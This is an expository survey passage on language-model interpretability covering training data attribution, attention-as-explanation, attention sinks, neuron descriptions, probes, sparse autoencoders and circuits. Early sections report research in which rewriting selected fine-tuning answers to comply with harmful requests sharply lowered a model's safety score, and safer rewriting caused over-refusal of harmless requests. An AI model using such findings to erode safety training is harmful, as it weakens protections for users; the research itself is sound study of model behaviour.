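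In a larger comparison, Berdoz and colleagues trained the model for one step on each method's top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. With ten Wikipedia passages, the average change was 78 percent for DABGO, 57 percent for BM25 and 8.9 percent for TrackStar, compared with 8.8 percent for random passages. TrackStar ran without one of its corrections in this test, but its result is still poor.

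In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a behaviour instead of individual texts: declining to answer unanswerable questions, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen or weaken this behaviour in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Then they retrained the models after deleting these examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their answers, each time changing 2.5 percent of the data. For comparison, they did the same with random examples.

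Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, with no reliable advantage over random choice. Influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of these changes. Rewriting the answers had much larger effects. The models declined more often when Luo and colleagues replaced the selected answers with refusals, and less often when they replaced them with attempts to answer. Both effects were larger than with randomly chosen examples.

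They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. On the safety test HarmBench, where a higher score is safer, the unmodified model scored 0.841. Deleting the supposedly helpful examples lowered the score only to 0.825, but rewriting their answers to comply with requests lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples. On another safety test, selecting examples by influence made almost no difference, with scores of 0.334 for selected examples and 0.346 for random ones. Rewriting answers to be safer also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

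Influence scores can identify training examples worth changing even when they fail to predict the effect of removing an example. But a rewritten answer contributes its own gradient, so its effect doesn't show that the original answer caused anything.

### Influence on a concept

Ordinary influence explains the loss on particular words, and this may be why it tends to find texts with similar wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the query loss with the model's activation along a chosen direction, such as one that corresponds to an "evil" persona:

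concept influence of *z* = ∇(activation along the direction) · H⁻¹∇L(*z*)

The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. For film reviews, one could use the sentiment direction in GPT-2 and look for the training texts that shaped it.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half normal and half harmful examples, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. A second language model rated how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were. Removing the training examples with the highest attribution scores and retraining lowered this rating in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20 percent of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on all of them.

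This success contrasts with the weak effects of deletion in Luo and colleagues' experiments, probably because the harmful examples were easy to tell from the rest. Half of each dataset was harmful by design, whereas Luo and colleagues deleted 2.5 percent of an ordinary fine-tuning set.

Kowal and colleagues studied a model's answer to a question about revenge and grouped the influential training examples by topic. Ordinary influence picked out topics such as legal terms and tax relief, which matched incidental phrases in the answer. Concept Influence picked out oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. These topics look more relevant, but the user chose the concept "evil" in advance, so the search would miss any other cause of the answer.

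A much simpler method takes only the dot product of an example's activations with the chosen direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. On a real set of assistant conversations, it found a 5 percent subset that improved the model's ability to follow instructions as much as the full set did, with an "evil" rating of 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3. But it sometimes failed completely when the harmful material was less obvious, such as mistakes in school maths solutions. It also measures only how much an example resembles the concept, so it doesn't estimate how training on that example would change the model.

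### How far the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal vectors, separate embedding models and word overlap. The rankings of 1,000 training documents had little in common across families. Even within the gradient family, the correlation between gradient similarity and influence functions was negligible.

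They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where chance accuracy is 50 percent. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only within a family. Between families, only word overlap and embedding models exceeded 65 percent. The test can overstate agreement because it fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. Two methods that rank all documents in exactly opposite orders would therefore predict each other perfectly.

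Schoenegger and Roth advise anyone who needs to replace a compute-heavy method with a lighter one to choose from the same family. They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim about a document's influence. In a dispute over whether a model learned from a particular author's work, either side could probably find a method that supports its case.

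## Attention weights as explanations

A transformer computes attention weights on every run, so they seem to offer an explanation for free. They are never negative, and for each position they add up to 1, which makes them easy to display as shading over the words. One head in one layer first computes a raw score for each position it can read from, and softmax turns these scores into the weights:

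score from *i* to *j* = (query at *i* · key at *j*) / √d

The query and the key are lists of d numbers that the head calculates from the current vectors at the two positions. Suppose "bad" has the query (2, 1, 0, 1) and "not" has the key (2, 1, 1, 1). The dot product is 6 and √d is √4 = 2, so the score is 6/2 = 3. With the scores used earlier for the other four words, the weight on "not" is again 0.62.

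At "bad", this head puts 62 percent of its attention weight on the position of "not". This weight describes only one head in one layer. BERT-base has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so the same pair of positions has 144 weights. A figure that shows "the attention" between two positions shows either one of these weights or an average of them.

### The 2019 dispute

The best-known argument about attention as explanation concerned older, simpler models. In most of them, a recurrent network called an LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer gives each word just one weight and uses these weights to average the vectors. A final layer then turns the average into a label.

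Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions, they should agree with other importance scores, and changing the weights should change the predictions. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

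They then kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often succeeded. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", yet the output stayed at 0.01. The main exception was a model that detected diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention did change its positive predictions, probably because a few words were decisive.

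The LSTM helps to explain these results, because the vector at "was" can already contain information about "waste". Suppose three words' vectors would produce logits of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 if the final layer received each one alone. Their weighted average then produces a logit between 1.9 and 2.1, whatever the attention weights are. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

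Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the more modest claim that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and compared the effect with that of zeroing a random weight. Zeroing the highest weight usually had the larger effect. But in models that weighted whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text, the label stayed the same under both changes in 84 to 90 percent of cases.

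Another test removed attention weights one after another until the model's label changed. Ranking the weights by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking them by attention. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

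In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and had chosen new weights separately for each text, so no single trained model had to produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own.

They first gave every word the same attention weight. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets, reasoning that attention can't explain predictions that don't need it. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained eight models from different random starting points. Attention hardly varied between models on short film-review sentences, but it varied so much on notes without diabetes that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights there looked less remarkable.

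The third test took the LSTM model's weights and fixed them in a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help. These are the F1 scores:

| Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
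| From the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial model comes from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one model per dataset to match the original predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On full film reviews, one such model kept an F1 score of 0.906, and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, although its attention diverged by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69. A complete model can therefore make nearly the same predictions with different attention, though the differences in attention were smaller than Jain and Wallace's. The adversaries in the table are more extreme, with a divergence of 0.615 on full reviews, which may partly explain why their weights were such poor guides.

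The two sides disagreed about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the output, and "waste" and "was" cannot both be the word responsible. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides one possible explanation, which isn't false just because another exists. They are right that the model used the original weights and not the substitutes. But most people who see "waste" highlighted will conclude that the prediction depended on the attention to "waste", and for that review the substitution shows that it didn't. The test with the simple network doesn't support this conclusion either, because it shows that the weights are informative about words across a dataset, not that they explain one decision.

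Later work narrowed the claims without settling them. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) found that in an LSTM with one common type of attention, vectors with higher weights tended to carry more information about the output, but not when the weights were nearly equal. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes two further objections: agreement with other scores is a poor test when those scores disagree with each other, and attention may explain more in tasks other than classifying single texts. The three papers from 2019 tested only non-transformer models with one or two layers of attention.

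### From weights to contributions

Each layer of a transformer mixes information between positions, so after a few layers the vector at "bad" also contains information from "not" and "film". A large weight on that position therefore isn't necessarily a large weight on the word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared its attention weights with the effect of replacing each input word with a placeholder. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

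A weight also determines only part of what the head passes on, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which it computes from the vector at the position it reads. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and "bad" a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths (norms) of 0.1 and 2, respectively. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and "bad" contributes one of length 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is five times as long even though "bad" has a quarter of the weight.

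Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring each token by its attention weight multiplied by the length of its value vector, measured after the head's output matrix is applied. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads give large weights to the token that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token's vectors are short, and tend to be shorter when the weight is larger (a correlation of −0.69). BERT also gives common words shorter vectors, but not smaller weights. The team also used attention in a German–English translation model to work out which words corresponded. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with weights alone and 25.0 percent with their score.

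The length of a contribution still doesn't show its direction. If one head adds 2 to the positive logit when it attends to "bad" and another subtracts 2, both contributions are long, but their effects on the logit cancel. Averaging attention over heads also hides this cancellation.

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema's own methods deal with the mixing across layers. Attention rollout first averages the heads in each layer. It then accounts for the running sum, which carries each position's old vector forward, by assuming that half of the new vector comes from attention and half from the old one:

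adjusted weights = 0.5 × attention weights + 0.5 for a position's link to itself

It then multiplies the adjusted weights along every path from a late position back to an input word and adds up the paths. As an invented example, take only the words "not" and "bad" in a two-layer GPT-type model. At "bad", the weight on "not" is 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2, and the rest stays on "bad". The adjusted weights on "not" are 0.3 and 0.1. The word "not" can reach the final vector at "bad" in two ways:

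- Through its own position in layer 1: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1
- Through the position of "bad" in layer 1: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

Rollout therefore gives "not" 0.37 and "bad" 0.63, although the raw weight on "not" in the second layer is only 0.2.

Attention flow treats the adjusted weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and finds the most that could flow from the final vector to each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so "not" gets 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 and "bad" gets 0.7. These scores don't have to add up to 1. Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by about 16 for flow and about 4 for rollout.

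In the verb experiment, the last layer's correlation with the replacement test rose from 0.29 for raw attention to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But on a small BERT-like model trained to classify sentiment, the last layer's correlation with gradient scores was only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. One likely weakness is that rollout and flow assume context contributes half of each token's new representation. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) found that it contributes considerably less. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in GPT-type models, rollout and flow give more weight to early tokens because every later position can attend to them.

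Rollout and flow produce the same scores whichever output is being explained. Gradient-weighted attention instead uses the gradient of a chosen output to show whether attention to a position raised or lowered that output. In an invented example, a head gives "bad" a weight of 0.5, and the gradient with respect to that weight is −1.2 for the positive logit and +1.2 for the negative one. Multiplying the weight by each gradient gives −0.6 for positive and +0.6 for negative. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) describes a method of this kind that replaces the raw weights with relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation and then combines the results across layers. The method removes negative contributions, so a map for "positive" would not show that this head's attention to "bad" counted against the label.

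### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces value zeroing, which measures an effect instead of estimating it from weights:

1. Choose a layer and a context word, such as "not".
2. Set that word's value vectors to zero in every head of the layer. Leave the queries and keys alone, so that all attention weights stay the same.
3. Run the rest of the layer, including its feed-forward block.
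4. Measure how far the layer's output at another position, such as "bad", has turned from its original direction.

Value zeroing removes only the information that the heads would have taken from "not", whereas deleting the word from the input would also change where they attend.

The test used sentences with one word missing, such as "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", where "pictures" determines that the missing verb is "do". In BERT, raw attention was worse than random scores at identifying the word that determines the verb, while value zeroing was best in all layers. An extended norm-based score that stopped before the feed-forward block suggested that BERT barely used this word, but including the block reversed that finding.

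Like Yin and Neubig's test, this one assumes that the model relies on the grammatically decisive word. BERT was right 96 percent of the time, which makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it for each sentence. Value zeroing also measures a change in one layer's vector, and that change may not affect what later layers compute. That may be one reason for its mixed results in Huang and Chan's tests.

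### Attention sinks

In GPT-type models, the most noticeable feature of an attention map is usually a bright column at the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads. It defines an attention sink as a token that draws a lot of attention but carries little information. A common explanation is that softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head must assign all of its attention even when no token is relevant.

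A large attention weight on the first token may have little to do with which word is there. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the attention weight that later tokens put on the first position in GPT-2 small. The average was 0.563, and it was still 0.561 when they set the first token's embedding to zero. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector to each embedding to mark its position, and when they gave the first token the vector for the second position, the weight dropped to 0.017. A large weight on "The" in "The film was not bad" is therefore poor evidence that the word matters to the model's prediction. Other models also have attention sinks, as these heavily weighted tokens are called, but lack some of the parts that produce the one in GPT-2, so the cause probably differs between architectures. In Llama-2-7B, *The Structural Origin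 of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the sink appears in the same layer where the first token's vector suddenly becomes very long.

An attention sink's vector can be long while the value vectors that heads compute from it are short. Many researchers have concluded that sinks do nothing, and that developers can remove heads that read mostly from them. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text. Two heads gave 0.76 and 0.78 of their attention to the sink. Removing the first improved results on a hallucination test by 1.4 percent, summed over its two parts, while removing the second worsened them by 3.9 percent.

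In another experiment, they set the largest number in the sink's keys to zero, which made most of the sink pattern disappear. Accuracy on two sets of questions about videos fell from 65.8 to 61.3 percent and from 54.1 to 48.6 percent. The drop may have occurred because the heads then had to read from other tokens, so it doesn't show that the sink's own content was useful. When they turned the heads' outputs at other positions towards the sink's value vector, results improved by less than one percentage point, which supports that claim more directly.

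Yoo and colleagues suggest that the sink adds nearly the same small vector at every position, like a constant in an equation. In the earlier invented example, the sink contributed a vector of length 0.08 and "bad" contributed one of length 0.4. If 50 heads each add a sink vector of length 0.08 in the same direction, the total length is 4, ten times that of the vector from "bad". A norm-based score for a single head would not show this combined effect. Yoo and colleagues' results may not apply to text-only models.

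Some sinks also have long value vectors. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect false answers from how strongly attention concentrates on a few tokens. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors, and many of the weaker sinks were in the answer itself. Binkowski et al. caution that this correlation doesn't show that the sinks cause false answers.

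### Patterns combined with interventions

Researchers can learn much more about a prediction from a head's attention pattern when they also change what the head does. Induction heads, which researchers have found in many transformers, are a good example. When a token has occurred before, an induction head reads mainly from the token that followed it the last time. In "Mira Voss arrived. Later, Mira", an induction head at the second "Mira" reads from "Voss" and raises the logit of "Voss" as the next word.

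The attention pattern alone shows only which tokens the head attends to. In an invented example, the model's logit for "Voss" is 4.0 higher than for another surname, "Lind". If ablating the head reduces the gap to 1.5, while ablating other heads in the same layer leaves it near 4.0, the head contributed to this prediction. Researchers can then restore the head, keep its attention weights fixed and replace only the value vector at "Voss" with the one from a text about "Mira Lind". If "Lind" now has the higher logit, the head was passing on which surname to repeat, not just that a surname should come next.

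The same approach works for retrieval heads, which attend to the relevant passage in a long document while the model copies a fact from it. If disabling these heads makes the model lose the fact, but disabling the same number of other heads does not, the attention pattern shows a route by which the fact reached the answer. Attention can also contribute to mistakes. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, disabling late attention in Llama improved its answers to negated prompts.

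If removing an attention head doesn't change a prediction, the head may still have contributed to it, because other heads may supply the same information in its absence. A large effect can also mislead, because setting a head's output to zero may put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal use. Replacing the output with its average over many texts, or with its value from a similar text, reduces that risk.

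## Neurons, learned features and circuits

To find out what a neuron in a language model does, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and write a label for what these texts have in common. Early researchers did this by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey the methods that grew out of this work, many of which follow the same steps:

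1. Run a large collection of texts through the model and keep the passages on which the neuron's activation is highest.
2. Give these passages to a second language model, with the activation at each token, and have it write a description.
3. Give only the description and a new text to a simulator, another language model, which predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

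In an invented example, a neuron's activations on the six words "The film was not bad but" are 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 10. From the description "the word 'but' after 'not bad'", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the actual activations. From the description "words used in film reviews", it predicts 0, 8, 0, 2, 6 and 2, and the correlation is −0.06.

Only about 1,000 of the GPT-2 XL neurons got descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf add that even a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at guessing patterns rather than a good description.

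### Neurons with several meanings

The strongest activations can also be misleading. Suppose the neuron's activation is 10 on "but" after "not bad" and 6 on dates in contracts. A researcher who searches film reviews will find only the first pattern, while one who searches legal documents will find only the second, and both will arrive at labels that look convincing. If the neuron then activates on a date in a review, the label about "not bad" will be the wrong explanation for that prediction. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a similar "interpretability illusion" in BERT, in which single neurons could appear to encode a concept without doing so. Feldhus and Kopf relate the illusion to the data, since a description can contain only concepts that occur in the texts.

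Neurons that activate on several unrelated patterns are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these meanings in *NeuronScope*. Their language-model agents split a first description of a neuron into single conditions, group similar ones, and rewrite a description for each group until it predicts the activations better. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in the layers they studied in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts are rough because they depend on how finely the method groups the conditions and cover only strong activations. Rewriting raised the descriptions' prediction scores by about 0.05 to 0.10, but in Llama they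 still reached only 0.39 to 0.52.

Even well-chosen example texts may not show which words caused an activation. A neuron that activates on "but" may depend on a "not" two words earlier, which highlighting "but" doesn't show. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) trace an activation back through the attention heads, hide every token that contributed little, and then ask a language model for a label. They sample weak activations as well as strong ones. They developed this method for learned features rather than neurons, and one learned feature in Gemma-2-2B turned out to activate on references to things the text had already mentioned.

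### Probes and their controls

Probing starts from a concept instead of a neuron. To test whether a layer contains information about sentiment, a researcher runs labelled reviews through the model, saves the layer's vectors and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from them. If the probe does well on new reviews, the information can be decoded from that layer.

But the probe may have learned the task on its own. A control task checks for this by giving every word an arbitrary label, so that "film" always belongs to class 1 and "bad" always to class 2. The researcher made these labels up, so the model can't have learned them, and a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Suppose a small probe gets 95 percent right on the real task and 60 percent on the control task, while a larger probe gets 97 and 92 percent. The small probe is better evidence about the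 model, even though it is less accurate on the real task.

Another control applies the same probe to a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested so many spots without correcting for chance. In interpretability, a "dead salmon" is an explanation that a method finds in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. The paper proposes comparing the result for the trained model with results for many random ones:

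p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper applied this test to BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Sentiment probes did much better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random ones in any layer. With part-of-speech probes, it could distinguish them only in the middle layers.

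These results don't show that the trained BERT lacks information about sentiment. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which words go with favourable reviews. The important measure is how much the trained layers add. In Pythia-160m, a probe could predict about 45 percent of the variation in places' coordinates from the embeddings alone. It could still predict 38 percent after random layers, and the trained layers improved slightly on this baseline.

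A probe can pass both controls and still find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a vector has two numbers, one for sentiment and one for verb tense, and every later part of the model multiplies the second by zero. A probe would decode tense perfectly, but changing the tense number would never change the label. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the information, as Tigges and colleagues did when they ablated the sentiment direction in GPT-2.

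### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are spread over many neurons, a better unit might be a direction in the model's vectors. Vectors with thousands of numbers have room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so a model could represent far more concepts than its vectors have numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these directions without anyone naming the concepts in advance. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use one with two layers. For a vector x from the language model, the first layer computes an activation for each learned feature *i*, and the second rebuilds the vector:

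fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + sum over all *i* of fᵢ × dᵢ

Here eᵢ holds the learned feature's input weights, dᵢ is its direction, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ × sum over all *i* of fᵢ × |dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activations, which leaves most learned features at zero for any one token. It includes the length |dᵢ| because training could otherwise evade the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

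For example, suppose x is (3.1, 3.9) and three learned features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The first two can rebuild x exactly with activations of 3.1 and 3.9. The third alone can approximate x with an activation of 5, which gives (3, 4) and a squared error of 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.70 for the exact solution and 0.02 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.52 for the approximate one. Training therefore favors using the third feature alone, despite the error.

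Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million learned features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. On average, fewer than 300 learned features were active per token. One feature activated strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

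Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen learned features and 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used each description to predict activations on new texts, as in the method of Bills and colleagues. The predictions were significantly better for the learned features on average. The learned features also mostly did not duplicate individual neurons. In a sample from the smallest autoencoder, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

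This is good evidence that learned features are easier to label, but it doesn't show that they account for the model's predictions. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the vectors, so they may miss up to 35 percent, which may matter for a given output. Studies of circuits often include this error as an extra unit that nobody can interpret. In the largest autoencoder, 65 percent of the learned features were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

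The list of learned features also depends on the autoencoder's size. A larger autoencoder may have several narrow learned features where a smaller one has a single general one, which is known as feature splitting. In an invented example, a single learned feature for negation might be replaced by separate ones for "not bad", "not good" and "never". In a related problem called absorption, the general learned feature remains but stops activating on cases that a narrower one covers. Someone who sees that "negation" was inactive on "The film was not bad" might wrongly conclude that the model had missed the negation. Random networks are a problem here too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable learned features in transformers with random weights.

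### From correlation to cause

A label describes when a neuron or learned feature is active. Finding out what it does to the output requires changing its activation, which researchers do in three main ways:

- Ablation sets the activation to zero or to its average over many texts.
- Activation patching replaces it with the value from a run on a different input.
- Steering raises or lowers it, by adding to it, multiplying it or fixing it at a chosen value.

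In a made-up example of patching, the gap between the positive and negative logits is +1.5 for "The film was not bad" and −2.5 for "The film was very bad". A researcher runs the second sentence but replaces one neuron's activation at "bad" with its value from the first. If the gap rises to +0.5, this activation has restored 3 of the 4 points of difference, or 75 percent. The percentage depends on the choice of second sentence and could be different with "The film was bad".

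Templeton and colleagues used steering to test a learned feature that activated on mistakes in computer code. It activated on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. When they fixed its activation at three times its maximum on code without mistakes, Claude produced an error message. When they fixed it at a large negative value on code with a mistake, Claude gave the output that correct code would have produced. These results support the label much better than a list of texts that activate the feature does. They show that the feature can cause these outputs, but because an activation of three times the maximum never occurs naturally, they don't show how much the feature contributes to an ordinary prediction.

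Attribution scores are an appealing way to rank learned features because intervening on every feature takes many runs. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether such rankings match the effects of real interventions. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the learned features of a sparse autoencoder for layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They scored 116 learned features by how much each contributed to a probe's output, then steered each one and measured the change in the gap between GPT-2's own logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

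For a probe with one hidden layer, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-times-input method agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the interventions:

| Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

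After correction for multiple tests, only the first two correlations with size were statistically significant, and none of the correlations with the signed effect were. The scores weakly indicated which learned features mattered, but did not reliably indicate whether those features pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". SHAP scores for a single sentence predicted the direction of ablation effects in that sentence better than averaged scores did, but the correlation was only about 0.1.

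Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited 100 sentences in each of two ways, so they knew where the change in sentiment came from. After they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a learned feature whose activation had changed above one whose activation hadn't about 79 percent of the time. After they deleted the sentiment word, this fell to 52 percent, barely better than chance. They suspect that a deletion changes many learned features slightly, which makes each change hard to detect.

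The study's design may explain part of the mismatch, because the scores describe the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2, and a probe can rely on information that GPT-2 doesn't use. SHAP may therefore have described the probe correctly. Even so, agreement between several attribution methods was no evidence that any of them had found what changed GPT-2's output. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task.

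### Circuits of neurons

A single neuron rarely accounts for a prediction, so researchers look for circuits. To test a candidate circuit of neurons, they ablate every neuron outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives, for example as a gap between two logits:

share kept = (gap with the other neurons ablated − gap with all neurons ablated) / (normal gap − gap with all neurons ablated)

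For example, the gap might normally be 4.0 and fall to 0 when all neurons are ablated. If ablating only the neurons outside the circuit leaves a gap of 3.8, the circuit preserves 95 percent of the original gap. A second test ablates only the circuit. If the gap is then 0.2, the rest of the model accounts for only 5 percent of the original gap, so little is missing from the circuit. Arora and colleagues call the first measure faithfulness and the second completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores.

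Arora and colleagues found that small circuits of neurons can account for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". Some sentences put a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They selected neurons using 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. Circuits of learned features from sparse autoencoders were no smaller, although many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they assumed neurons were too tangled to form small circuits.

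They attribute the poor reputation of neurons to two choices in earlier comparisons. Researchers had measured the output of the feed-forward block, where the last matrix has already mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons' activations. This choice alone made circuits about 100 times as large. The earlier comparisons had also mostly used Integrated Gradients to select units, and switching to RelP closed the remaining gap.

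This result is compatible with the comparison of 100 learned features and 100 neurons, because the two studies measured different things. Templeton and colleagues asked how well a short description predicts when a unit is active across all kinds of text, while Arora and colleagues asked how few units control one behaviour. A neuron with five meanings is hard to label, but perhaps only one of them matters in sentences about parents and secretaries. However, the sentences followed simple templates, and the test ablated neurons but left the attention heads intact, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The connections are also much harder to survey than the neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to keep 80 percent of the behaviour.

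### From Dallas to Austin

A model could answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned to go directly from Dallas to Austin. Both produce the same answer, so finding out which one the model used requires examining its internal computation.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this kind of question in 2025 with attribution graphs, which are maps of the contributions behind one prediction. Their graphs used cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what a feed-forward block does to its input instead of rebuilding a vector. Golimblevskaia and colleagues explain why this makes contributions easy to calculate. In the simplest case, the contribution of an earlier learned feature to a later one is

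activation of the earlier one × (its output direction · the later one's input weights)

Suppose a learned feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and the output direction (1, 0.5), and a feature that promotes "Austin" has the input weights (0.5, 1). The dot product is 1, so the Texas feature contributes 4 to the "Austin" feature. The dot product is the same for every prompt, but the activation varies, so in a question about Chicago the Texas feature's activation and contribution would both be zero. A more accurate version of this calculation also follows the signal through the layers between the two features, with nonlinear factors frozen as in RelP.

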